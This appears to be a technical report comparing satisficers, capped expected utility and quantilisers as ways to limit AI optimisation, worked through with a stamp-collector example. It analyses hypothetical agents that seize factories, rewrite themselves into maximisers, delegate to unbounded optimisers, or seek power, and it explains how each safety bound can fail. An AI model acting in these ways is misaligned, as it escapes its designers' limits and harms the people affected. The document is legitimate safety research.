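Capping the utility of each outcome changes the utility function, but the agent still maximises expected utility. But no change to the utility function can reproduce the effect of capping each plan's expected utility, as two pairs of plans show.

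With a cap of 100, a plan that yields 120 stamps for certain ties with one that yields 100 for certain, because both score 100. If each plan instead has a 50% chance of going ahead and yields nothing otherwise, the averages are 60 and 50. Both are below the cap, so the agent strictly prefers the first plan.

This breaks the independence axiom, one of the conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for expected utility to represent them. The axiom requires an agent that is indifferent between two prospects to stay indifferent when each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportions. The usual argument for the axiom is that the third prospect adds the same possibilities to both sides, so it should not affect the comparison.

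Suppose that some utility function v, defined on the number of stamps, did give the same ranking as the capped average. The tie between the sure plans would require v(120) = v(100). But then

0.5 × v(120) + 0.5 × v(0) = 0.5 × v(100) + 0.5 × v(0),

and the agent would also be indifferent between the two coin-toss plans. It isn't, so no such function exists. Capping each outcome does not cause this problem, because 120 stamps count as 100 in both comparisons and the coin-toss plans score 50 each.

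The failure occurs because the value of the extra 20 stamps depends on what else could have happened. They add nothing if the agent is certain of at least 100 stamps, but they bring the average closer to the cap if it might end up with none. An ordinary utility function gives each outcome a fixed value, so it can't represent that dependence.

The exception is an agent that breaks every tie in favour of the higher uncapped average. It always chooses the plan with the highest E[U], so the original utility function describes its choices perfectly and the cap has no effect. Breaking ties in favour of the lower average doesn't produce a maximiser. This agent would choose a sure 100 stamps over a sure 120, so a matching utility function could not assign more utility to 120 stamps than to 100. But the agent would also choose a 50 per cent chance of 120 stamps over a 51 per cent chance of 100, because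 the first averages 60 stamps and the second 51. A function that assigned no more utility to 120 stamps than to 100, and more to 100 than to none, would give the 51 per cent chance the higher expected utility.

The forum question *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* considers a utility U between 0 and 1 and a satisficer that stops at the first action whose expected utility exceeds one half. It notes that maximising min(U, 1/2) would not reproduce this satisficer, because that caps the utility of each outcome rather than the expected utility of each action. It also notes that a maximiser can always be made to copy the satisficer by giving utility 1 to every world in which the agent acts as the satisficer would, and 0 to all others.

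That function reproduces the satisficer's behaviour. It doesn't contradict the proof above, because it depends on the agent's actions as well as the number of stamps. But it isn't much use, since one must already know what the satisficer would do, including how it breaks ties, to write it down. The questioner set it aside because it was not compact and asked for one of intermediate complexity, adding that such an equivalence would probably make alignment look more difficult.

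Nobody in the discussion supplied one. One person recommended quantilisation as a better way to deal with flawed utility functions, and the questioner found this relevant but did not accept it as an answer. A later reply was that the problem seemed underspecified. A maximiser can compare any options it is offered, but a satisficer, on a minimal definition, only has to pick something acceptable, so the definition does not settle what it does when every option is above the threshold. The proof above shows that no utility function of the outcomes will work for an agent that is indifferent between tied plans. If the agent breaks ties, the answer depends on how it breaks them.

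### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong considers an agent that can rewrite itself as well as choose among plans that affect the world. He first observes that expected utility is at least as high with a maximiser of U around as with a satisficer, because the maximiser always makes the best available decision and the satisficer sometimes does not. He makes an exception for when other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers.

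Suppose the satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold. It could also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser, which would then carry out the strategy. Armstrong says the rewrite is the easier route if the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple. He concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless the designers have found an exceedingly good way to forbid such rewrites.

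The argument needs an extra assumption, as the stamp collector example shows. The collector could also have a plan F, in which it rewrites itself as an uncapped maximiser that then seizes the factories. Plan F also averages about 999,000 stamps, so it scores 100 and ties with C, D and E. The satisficer has no more reason to choose F than to place the larger order. Several commenters likewise objected that an agent whose expected utility already reaches the threshold has no incentive to raise it further. The score takes no account of ease, so Armstrong's appeal to the easier route matters only if the agent breaks ties in favour of easy plans or tends to find them first.

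One commenter thought that a satisficer would avoid becoming a maximiser. Given a choice between 20 paperclips for certain and a 90 per cent chance of an astronomically large number, a maximiser would take the gamble, but the commenter expected a satisficer to take the 20 paperclips because it would be sure to remain satisfied. The reply was that both options already reach the expected-utility threshold, and the agent has no motive to stay above it afterwards. Adding that motive could backfire, because an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold could blind itself or switch itself off after reaching it, to avoid learning anything that would lower its expected utility.

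Others thought the problem was Armstrong's definition. One critic compared his satisficer to a man who wants as much money as possible and is honest only because of a law he can suspend whenever he likes. The critic proposed building the threshold into the agent's utility, which would equal the expected number of paperclips up to nine, and nine beyond that. The critic said this agent would be indifferent between staying a satisficer and becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replied that it was just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. But the critic had capped the expected number, giving min(E[U], 9), which no bounded utility function can reproduce. The critic was right about the indifference, which also applies to Armstrong's own satisficer.

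If "satisficer" instead means an agent that caps the utility of each outcome, becoming an uncapped maximiser could lower its score, since the maximiser might gamble everything on a lottery. Another proposal defines a satisficer as an agent that subtracts the effort of searching and calculating from its utility, and so stops when further effort isn't worthwhile. As a commenter replied, such an agent is already a maximiser, with that effort included in its utility.

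Another objection was that a satisficer with several goals would not want to maximise one of them, because this could prevent it from achieving the others. The reply was to combine the goals into one, by subtracting each goal's threshold from its value and counting only the smallest surplus. The combined goal isn't quite equivalent to the separate ones, for the same reason that the two caps differ. Suppose the agent wants an average of at least 9 units of each of two goods, and a coin toss decides which good it gets 20 units of, with none of the other. Both goods average 10, but one is always 9 below its threshold, so the combined measure averages −9. Even so, the objection only applies to goals that the agent has. A satisficer could hand over to a maximiser that met all the satisficer's thresholds but ignored everything else that people care about.

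### The game show

In one kind of case, a satisficer has a positive reason to change itself. A commenter called BruceyB gave the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show with a target of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down.

Sally knows that if she wins she will accept the 9, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected number of paperclips is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she turned herself into a maximiser first, she would hold out for the 10, and her expected number would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which meets it. Armstrong added the example to his post.

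This is the failure of independence again. For an agent with a target of nine, 9 and 10 paperclips tie when they are certain, but the tie disappears when each is mixed with a chance of 8. Sally therefore cares which of the two she will choose until she wins the toss. If she tossed a second coin to choose between them, she would average 9.5 after a win but only 8.75 overall, which is below her target, so she needs to be sure of choosing the 10.

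Sally doesn't have to become a maximiser to do that. She could make a binding promise to refuse the first prize, raise her target to 10 for the rest of the show, or commit to a whole policy before the toss. Armstrong took the example to show that a satisficer that commits to whole policies would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that if several policies reach the target, the agent can still choose among them with its original tie-breaking rule. If Sally's target had been 8.5, for instance, accepting the 9 would have been good enough.

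A result about maximisers helps explain why committing to a policy makes self-modification unnecessary. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation in advance, so as to maximise expected utility. They assume that only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does. For any policy that involves rewriting itself, another policy then has the same outward behaviour and expected utility without the rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

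The argument extends to a satisficer that chooses whole policies. Two policies with the same expected utility also have the same capped score, so if a policy that involves self-rewriting reaches the threshold, some policy without it does too. The extension has the same limitation as the original theorem, which Demski and colleagues call "not very satisfying", because a powerful agent can't realistically work out its whole policy at once. For an agent that chooses one response at a time, they have to assume that its separate choices fit together well, which Sally's do not.

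### Accepting a maximiser without wanting one

Yudkowsky calls a way of thinking reflectively consistent if an agent that has it, and can change itself, will approve of building others that have it. In *Reflective stability*, he defines a way of thinking as reflectively stable if the agent will build *only* successors that share it, which is a stronger property. Wanting paperclips is reflectively stable, since a paperclip maximiser only tries to build other paperclip maximisers. Satisficing is reflectively consistent but not stable, because a satisficer may approve of either a satisficing or a maximising successor, as long as it expects the result to reach its threshold.

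Armstrong goes further in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) and says that satisficers aren't reflectively consistent, because in some situations they prefer to become maximisers. The two views can be reconciled. A satisficer will approve of another satisficer if it expects the other to reach the threshold, and normally it does expect this. Sally is an exception because she can predict that a copy of herself would accept the first prize and fall short of the threshold.

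So the title of Armstrong's original post is too strong. A satisficer does not generally want to become a maximiser, and when it does have a reason to change, a smaller change is often enough. His warning about danger is better supported, because it requires only that the agent be willing to become a maximiser. Creating a maximiser is an acceptable plan whenever the maximiser would reach the threshold, and capping expected utility doesn't make that plan less acceptable. If the stamp collector picks uniformly at random from C, D, E and F, it seizes the factories half the time, either directly or through the maximiser it has become.

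The agent needn't rewrite itself for this to happen. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought the real problem was that a satisficer may find it simple and effective to build a separate maximiser to gather resources, which might keep running after the satisficer had met its target. Yudkowsky observes on Arbital that a clever enough person avoiding work might do the same. He adds that extra optimisation could enter in smaller ways, since at many steps in its thinking an agent could take the highest-ranking solution as easily as a random good one. A ban on self-modification would prevent none of these behaviours. A tie-breaking rule that chose among acceptable plans in proportion to their weights in the base distribution would make these behaviours rare, provided that the trusted person would hardly ever choose them.

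## Quantilisers: drawing from the best fraction of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser uses the base distribution first to decide which plans are good enough and then to choose among them. It accepts the highest-scoring plans that together make up a share q of the base distribution, so its threshold is the score of the worst accepted plan. A satisficer's threshold is fixed in advance, so its pool of acceptable plans can be of any size.

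### The rule, step by step

The agent lists its plans from the highest score to the lowest and adds up their base probabilities from the top until the total reaches q. Suppose that q = 0.10 and the score is expected utility. Seizing the factories (plan E) comes first and takes up 0.01, and the lottery gamble (plan D) brings the total to 0.05. The larger order (plan C) has a base probability of 0.15, which is more than the 0.05 still free. It straddles the boundary, so only 0.05 of it enters the pool. The small purchase and the ordinary order stay out. The agent then draws from the pool, which means dividing each plan's share by q:

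- E: 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10
- D: 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40
- C: 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.50

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the rule with a threshold M, the lowest number for which the plans scoring above M have a total base probability of at most q. Let P₀(a) be the base probability of plan a and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. Then

- Q(a) = P₀(a)/q if plan a scores above M,
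- Q(a) = 1 − (total base probability of the plans above M)/q if a is the plan on the boundary,
- Q(a) = 0 for every other plan.

In the example M is 114, the score of the larger order.

When several plans tie at the threshold, Carey, like Taylor, lets the designer rank them in any way. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) avoids this arbitrary choice by dividing the remaining probability among the tied plans in proportion to their base probabilities. If two equally good orders with base probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 replaced the larger order, the first would get two thirds of the remaining 0.50 and the second one third.

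The next table gives the probability of each plan for several values of q.

| q | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When q = 1, the agent copies the trusted person. As q shrinks, it turns into a maximiser, but only among plans the person might choose.

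The lottery ranks highly in this table because plans are scored by their uncapped average. At q = 0.10 the agent has only a 58 per cent chance of obtaining at least 100 stamps. Ranking by capped utility leaves only the larger order and the factory seizure in the pool, which raises the chance to about 95 per cent. A designer can therefore combine a cap with quantilisation, using the cap to change which plans rank highly and q to limit how far the agent can depart from the base distribution.

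### The cost bound

Taylor proved the cost bound, which MIRI illustrates with factors of 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01.

The proof begins with the probabilities. A plan that lies wholly inside the pool has probability P₀(a)/q. The boundary plan contributes at most its whole base probability, so it can't get more than that, and a plan outside the pool gets nothing. Hence Q(a) ≤ P₀(a)/q for every plan. Now let h(a) be the hidden cost of plan a, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

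Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P₀(a)h(a).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution.

Suppose that seizing the factories has a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other plans have none. The trusted person's expected cost is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so a quantiliser with q = 0.10 can have an expected cost of at most 100. It reaches that limit because it seizes the factories with probability 0.10. A maximiser's cost would be 1,000. If the larger order had the hidden cost instead, the expected cost would rise only from 150 for the trusted person to 500 for the quantiliser, because just a third of that plan's probability is in the pool.

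The proof never uses the ranking, so the bound holds even when the score is badly wrong. It also holds however finely someone divides the plans. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* worried that a superintelligent agent could fill the pool with thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous plan. The reply was that the plans come from the trusted distribution, so the agent can't add its own. A thousand variations of a plan that people hardly ever choose still have a tiny total probability.

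The bound covers a single decision. Over many decisions, correlated costs can compound and exceed it. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions, but only by assuming that the costs are independent.

### Why no other rule does better

A designer who knows nothing about the hidden cost might require that its expected value grow by a factor of at most 1/q for *every* possible cost function. This is equivalent to requiring that the agent choose each plan a with probability at most P₀(a)/q. If the cost is 1 for a and 0 for all other plans, the expected cost is the probability of choosing a, so the limit is necessary. The previous proof shows that it is also sufficient.

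With q = 0.10, the limits in the example are 0.10 for E, 0.40 for D, 1.5 for C, 3 for B and 5 for A. The last three don't bind, since no probability exceeds 1. The designer wants the highest average score within these limits. If a rule gives some probability to a worse plan while a better plan is still below its limit, moving a little of that probability to the better plan raises the average without breaking any limit. The best rule therefore gives E its full 0.10, D its full 0.40, and C the remaining 0.50, which are the probabilities the quantiliser gives them.

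So a designer who knows only that the trusted distribution has a low expected cost can't get a better average score than the quantiliser's without loosening the limit. An agent that copies the trusted person also keeps within the limit, so one commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* went too far in claiming that being a quantiliser is the *only* way to keep the cost within N times that of the safe distribution for every unknown goal.

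A plan with a base probability of zero has a limit of zero. Carey shows that a strategy with any chance of choosing such a plan has no guarantee, because the plan could be arbitrarily bad without adding to the cost of the demonstrations. If there is a continuous range of plans, each one can have probability zero. In that case, an agent that settles on one best plan has no guarantee either, even if its score includes a bonus for resembling people.

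### What the guarantee needs

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, which therefore has to be low. If seizing the factories had a hidden cost of a billion, the trusted person's 1 per cent chance of doing it would carry an expected cost of 10 million, and a quantiliser with q = 0.10 would raise this to 100 million. If the person would do it only once in a billion decisions, the expected cost would be 1 for the person and 10 for the quantiliser.

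*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small example to show how much the choice of q matters even when the base distribution is decent. A text generator gives one of three answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores under a flawed reward are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, but it ranks the rare third answer, which is the worst, above both, so aggressive optimisation shifts probability to it.

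With these figures, the quantiliser's average acceptability is about 0.88 at q = 0.5 and 0.80 at q = 0.1, compared with 0.74 for the original generator and 0.4 for a maximiser. Below a q of about 0.064, the quantiliser does worse than the original generator. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless specifying that reward takes an astronomical number of bits. But with any amount of information about the true reward, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough.

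Taylor also worried that ordinary actions may already carry very large costs. Through butterfly effects, nearly everything a person does might turn out very well or very badly in the long run. People can't tell which, so the good and bad effects cancel on average. But this doesn't help the proof, which includes only costs.

Suppose that an order placed in an even-numbered minute eventually prevents a disaster with a cost of 1,000, while one placed in an odd-numbered minute causes such a disaster. A person who orders at random does no net harm on average, but the costs counted alone average 500. If odd-minute orders score very slightly higher in stamps, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 places only those and causes a disaster every time. Its expected cost of 1,000 is twice 500, exactly the most the bound allows, but it no longer places the even-minute orders whose benefits cancelled the cost.

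### When quantilising is the best choice

Carey treats the true value of a plan as its explicit score plus an implicit part that the designer left out. The agent has human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that the implicit part averages at least −k across them. A good teacher will mostly respect a requirement in practice even if they forget to state it. Carey compares strategies by the lowest average value they could have under this assumption. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the implicit part can be.

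| Implicit part | Best strategy | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0, but can be arbitrarily bad | Quantilise | Quantiliser's average score − k/q |
| Never below −L, but can be arbitrarily good | Maximise the score or copy people | Highest score − L, or people's average score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Copy people | People's average score − k |

The first row is Taylor's original case. Carey extends it to cases where the implicit part has a positive upper limit. This lowers the guarantee but still favours quantilising.

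In the second row, no plan can be catastrophic. Maximising then loses at most L, and copying people loses at most k on average. Carey shows that any mixture of the two guarantees at most a weighted average of their results, so a quantiliser between these extremes never beats the better of the two.

If there is no limit on how harmful or beneficial a plan can be, every departure from the demonstrations is risky. An agent that doesn't copy people exactly must take some plan more often than they do and another less often. The first plan could be enormously harmful and the second enormously beneficial, in amounts that cancel out at the rates people take them but not at the agent's rates. The odd-minute and even-minute orders are an example.

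Carey's first case also gives a way to choose q. Suppose that the stamp collector ranks plans by utility capped at 100 and that the trusted person's plans cause hidden harm averaging 10 in the same units. The stamp collector's average hidden harm is then at most 10/q, and subtracting this limit from its average score gives the guarantee.

| q | Average capped score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guarantee |
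|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 10 | 57.3 |
| 0.46 | 91.8 | 21.7 | 70.1 |
| 0.16 | 95.3 | 62.5 | 32.8 |
| 0.10 | 95.5 | 100 | −4.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.9 | 1,000 | −900.1 |

The best choice is q = 0.46, where the pool holds the two sensible orders and the factory seizure. Lowering q to 0.10 adds less than 4 stamps to the score but 78 to the possible cost. An agent that could also do nothing, at no cost, should prefer that to quantilising at 0.10. The best q depends on k. If the person's hidden cost averaged 70, copying the person would give the best guarantee. If it averaged only 0.01, the best q would be 0.01, and the agent would seize the factories every time. A designer who underestimates k will therefore set q too low.

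Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, a car has to leave a valley and reach a finish line, but the score rewards being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, but the score rewards leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player can earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Carey compared an agent that maximised the score, an agent that imitated human play, and quantilisers that imitated only the best-scoring human attempts.

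The maximiser exploited the flaw in all three tasks and achieved worse true results than the quantilisers. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator at hopping, but larger values of q brought no substantial improvement there. In the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey points to two sources of error: the quantilisers learned from a limited sample of human play, and they only approximated the distribution that the theory describes. The experiments support quantilising over maximising a flawed score much more strongly than they support quantilising over imitation.

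### A maximiser with only a few bits of output

One critic argued in a forum post that a quantiliser is effectively a maximiser whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits, or ten bits for q = 1/1,024. The critic took this as a sign of failure, because MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory.

The first half of the argument considers a maximiser that can choose any instruction of up to n bits. The critic assumes that a randomly drawn strategy amounts to any given n-bit instruction with a probability of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ, so the best short instruction takes up about that share of the base distribution. If q is no larger than this share, everything in the quantiliser's pool is at least as good as that instruction, and the quantiliser does at least as well as the maximiser.

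In the second half, a fixed pseudorandom generator produces a numbered list of strategies sampled from the base distribution. About one in every 1/q entries belongs to the top fraction q, so one almost certainly appears within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. The maximiser only has to output that entry's number, which takes a few more than log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.1, the chance that none of the first 50 entries is in the top tenth is about 0.5 per cent. Identifying one of 50 entries takes six bits, while log₂(10) is about 3.3.

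Both halves of the criticism are about performance, and the critic was thinking of a base distribution of random strategies. The respondent argued that a quantiliser is safe or capable only relative to its base distribution. A robot given random motor commands will nearly always twitch on the floor, so q would have to be extremely small before the robot made any coffee. But if the base distribution imitates people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.25 does better than those people. The respondent agreed that this is technically equivalent to an imitation of a human plus a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which select what the imitated human does. The bits measure how much the agent adds to the base distribution, and adding two bits to ordinary human behaviour is much less worrying than choosing a long program from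 all possible programs.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* supports this reply with a result about quantilisers whose base distribution gives every available outcome the same probability. If one choice leads to a single outcome and another leads to either of two, shuffling the utilities among the three outcomes makes the quantiliser favour the choice with two outcomes in at least twice as many arrangements as it favours the other. Maximisers and satisficers that pick at random among acceptable outcomes have the same tendency. In Pac-Man, this means staying alive, since death rules out most of the possible outcomes. Drawing at random from the top fraction therefore doesn't remove the tendency to keep options open if the base distribution makes ordinary behaviour no more likely than other behaviour.

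Similar performance also doesn't imply the same cost bound. A maximiser that searches a fixed list takes the same plan every time, however rarely the trusted person would choose it. Drawing a fresh list of N plans for each decision restores a bound, because the probability that a given plan appears on the list is at most N times its base probability. Taking the best of the N draws therefore multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most N. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommended this method as simpler than quantilising and almost as good. With ten draws from the stamp collector's base distribution, the agent seizes the factories 9.6 per cent of the time, gambles 30.6 per cent, places the larger order 49.1 per cent and the ordinary order 10.6 per cent. It has the same cost bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.10, but it isn't a quantiliser because it sometimes takes plan B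 and even plan A.

### Handing the decision to a maximiser

MIRI argues that a quantiliser, unlike a satisficer, can avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser, because building one is not necessarily a good way to quantilise. If delegating to a maximiser is "bizarre" under the base distribution, the quantiliser will seldom do it, even when it would bring the highest expected utility. Arbital treats this as the key idea in quantilisation, because the agent is not "just as happy" to rewrite itself as a maximiser or to build a more powerful optimiser.

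A quantiliser is at most 1/q times as likely as the trusted person to take any given action. If the person would build a maximiser once in a billion decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.10 will do so at most once in 100 million. However, the rule doesn't penalise delegation itself. If building a maximiser has the highest score, the quantiliser does it the full 1/q times as often as the person would.

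MIRI's reason therefore fails if delegation is common in the base distribution. Suppose the trusted person hands one job in twenty to powerful optimising software, and these jobs bring the most stamps. A quantiliser with q = 0.10 then hands over half its jobs, and one with q = 0.05 hands over all of them. The reason also fails if q is no larger than the probability of delegating, however rare delegation is. If the base distribution samples random programs, maximisers may not be rarer than other programs that do the job equally well.

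The limit on rare plans applies to good ones too. Arbital notes that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable as things stand, a quantiliser would probably not achieve them. At q = 0.10, a plan that people would choose once in a million decisions has at most a one in 100,000 chance of being chosen, even if it is the only plan that would prevent a disaster.

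## A satisficer that draws from the base distribution

With a cap of 100 stamps on expected utility, the larger order (plan C), the lottery gamble (plan D) and seizing the factories (plan E) all score 100. Suppose the agent breaks this tie by drawing one of the three at random, in proportion to how often the trusted person would choose each. Their base probabilities are 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.20. Dividing each by 0.20 gives the agent's probabilities:

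- C: 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75
- D: 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20
- E: 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05

A quantiliser with q = 0.20 chooses the plans with exactly these probabilities. So capping expected utility reproduces quantilisation, as the forum participant suggested it might, provided the agent breaks ties in this way.

### Why the two rules agree

Let S be the set of plans that share the top score, and let P₀(S) be their total base probability. An agent that draws from the base distribution restricted to S takes each plan a in S with probability P₀(a)/P₀(S). Its implied q is P₀(S).

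Suppose a quantiliser ranks plans by the same score and has q = P₀(S). It fills its pool from the top of the ranking, so the plans in S go in first. Their total base probability is q, so they fill the pool exactly, with no lower plan included and no boundary plan to split. The quantiliser therefore chooses each plan a in S with probability P₀(a)/q = P₀(a)/P₀(S), so it behaves identically to the satisficer.

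The proof works for any score, as long as the trusted person has some chance of choosing a plan in S. When the score is capped expected utility, the top 20 per cent contains the same plans whether the quantiliser ranks them by the capped or the uncapped average, because every plan that reaches the cap has a higher average than every plan that doesn't.

If no plan reaches the cap, S usually contains only the best plan, so the agent is both a maximiser and a quantiliser with a small q. With a cap of two million stamps, for example, its implied q is 0.01.

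MIRI describes quantilisation as a formalisation of satisficing. The questioner in *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* likewise called a quantiliser a "more accurate formalization" of a satisficer, defining a satisficer as an agent that searches for an action above a threshold and takes the first one it finds. Whether that is true depends on how the agent searches, because an agent that always considers seizing the factories first fits this definition and seizes them every time.

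### Taking the first acceptable plan

A random search gives the right result. The agent draws a plan from the base distribution, works out its expected utility, and takes the plan if that is at least 100 stamps. Otherwise it draws again.

To end up with plan a on the third draw, the agent must reject two plans and then draw a. This has probability (1 − q)² × P₀(a), where q is the probability that a draw is acceptable. Adding up the possibilities for every number of draws gives

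P₀(a) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = P₀(a)/q,

which is the quantiliser's probability again.

The search takes 1/q draws on average. With a cap of 100, that is five draws, and the chance of needing more than 20 is about 1 per cent. With a cap of 150, the larger order is no longer good enough, and the average rises to 20 draws. The agent only has to sample from the base distribution and judge each plan it draws. It doesn't need to know q or have a list of all the plans or their base probabilities.

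### Only this tie-breaking rule keeps the bound

Because the agent is a quantiliser with q = 0.20, the cost bound limits each plan to five times its base probability.

No other way of choosing among the tied plans keeps the same bound. The bound limits the probability of each plan a in S to at most P₀(a)/q, and these limits add up to 1. The agent always takes a plan from S, so its probabilities also add up to 1. If it takes one plan less often than its limit, it has to take another more often than its limit. It can therefore keep the bound only by taking each plan with probability exactly P₀(a)/q.

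This also rules out some tie-breaking rules that look safe. An agent that breaks ties in favour of the lowest average always places the larger order and never seizes the factories. But it places that order about 6.7 times as often as the trusted person does, and the bound allows only five. If the harm is hidden in the larger order, perhaps because the seller is a fraud, this agent causes more of it than the bound permits. A designer who knows that the order is harmless and the seizure is harmful should prefer the lowest-average rule, but the bound is meant for a designer who doesn't know where the harm lies.

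### The other cap gives a different q

The same argument applies to an agent that caps the utility of each outcome. Only the factory seizure has the top score, so the agent's implied q is 0.01, and its expected cost is bounded at 100 times that of the base distribution instead of five times.

The two ways of capping are therefore not equivalent under uncertainty, even with the same cap, base distribution and tie-breaking rule. If each plan's outcome were certain, the two scores would be equal, and both agents would have the same implied q. The next table compares the two agents for other caps.

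| Cap c | Top set when capping E[U] | Implied q | Top set when capping U | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A, B, C, D, E | 1 | A | 0.50 |
| 60 | B, C, D, E | 0.50 | E | 0.01 |
| 100 | C, D, E | 0.20 | E | 0.01 |
| 150 | D, E | 0.05 | E | 0.01 |
| 500 | E | 0.01 | E | 0.01 |

With a cap of 50, capping each outcome produces the safer agent in this example. The small purchase is the only plan certain to bring 50 stamps, so that agent always chooses it. An agent that caps expected utility at 50 finds every plan acceptable, so it copies the trusted person, including the occasional seizure.

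But a small change in the cap can reverse this result. If the cap rises from 50 to 50.1, seizing the factories scores 0.999 × 50.1, or about 50.05, just above the small purchase's 50. The agent switches from never seizing the factories to always seizing them. If the agent caps expected utility instead, the same change only removes the small purchase from the acceptable plans, which raises the probability of a seizure from 1 to 2 per cent.

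The two agents also respond differently to the nearly certain sixth plan from the section on capped utility, which a trusted person would choose once in a billion decisions. The agent that caps each outcome takes it every time. If the plan brings 200 stamps, the agent that caps expected utility at 100 also finds it acceptable, but takes it only about once in 200 million decisions.

### Fixing the threshold or fixing q

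Even with the right tie-breaking rule, a satisficer and a quantiliser agree only in a particular situation, because the satisficer has a fixed threshold while the quantiliser has a fixed q.

The next table starts with a satisficer whose threshold is 100 and a quantiliser with q = 0.20, and then changes one thing at a time. The last two columns give the probability of seizing the factories.

| Situation | Satisficer's implied q | Satisficer | Quantiliser |
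|---|---|---|---|
| Original five plans | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Larger order succeeds only 80% of the time | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary order never fails | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trusted person does nothing in 99% of decisions | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

In the second row, the larger order averages only 96 stamps and no longer meets the threshold. The satisficer can now draw only the lottery or the factories, so it becomes four times as likely to seize the factories. The quantiliser still ranks the larger order third and behaves as before. In the third row, the ordinary order averages 100 stamps and meets the threshold, which makes the satisficer safer. The quantiliser still leaves the ordinary order out, because other plans already fill the top fifth of the base distribution.

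So a satisficer takes more risk as its task gets harder. This is reassuring if the designer sets a modest target that ordinary plans can nearly always reach, but dangerous if ordinary plans stop working and nobody notices.

The last row shows a weakness of fixing q. Suppose that the trusted person does nothing about stamps 99 per cent of the time, and that the five plans share the remaining 1 per cent in their old proportions. The quantiliser then does nothing 95 per cent of the time, because doing nothing makes up most of its top fifth. The satisficer still always picks a plan that yields at least 100 stamps, but it is now 500 times as likely as the person to seize the factories. To judge whether that is acceptable, the designer needs to know how the person behaves on the rare occasions when they obtain at least 100 stamps.

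Writers do not always say which of the two parameters defines a quantiliser. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives its "quantilising agent" a fixed threshold, δ, and leaves open the question of when an agent could adapt δ while interacting with its environment. In this report's terms, an agent with a fixed threshold is a satisficer, and it would become a quantiliser if it adapted the threshold to keep q constant.

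Some values of q have no matching threshold. With the original five plans, a threshold above 90 and up to 114 gives q = 0.20, one above 114 and up to 200 gives q = 0.05, and one above 200 gives q = 0.01. No threshold gives q = 0.10, because the satisficer must accept all or none of the larger order's probability, while the quantiliser with q = 0.10 includes only a third of it.

A satisficer can still reproduce that quantiliser if it chooses its threshold at random. Suppose it uses a threshold of 100 with probability 2/3 and 150 with probability 1/3. It then places the larger order with probability 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.50, takes the lottery with probability 2/3 × 0.20 + 1/3 × 0.80 = 0.40, and seizes the factories with probability 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.10. When there are many plans, each with a small probability, the gaps between the possible values of q shrink and randomising the threshold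 becomes unnecessary.

The jumps also matter for safety. *Embedded Agency* describes a quantiliser's risk level as a knob that appears to improve performance as someone turns it, while increasing the risk, until a failure that may be sudden. A satisficer's threshold works the same way, but with larger steps. Raising it by one stamp, from 114 to 115, quadruples the probability of a seizure.

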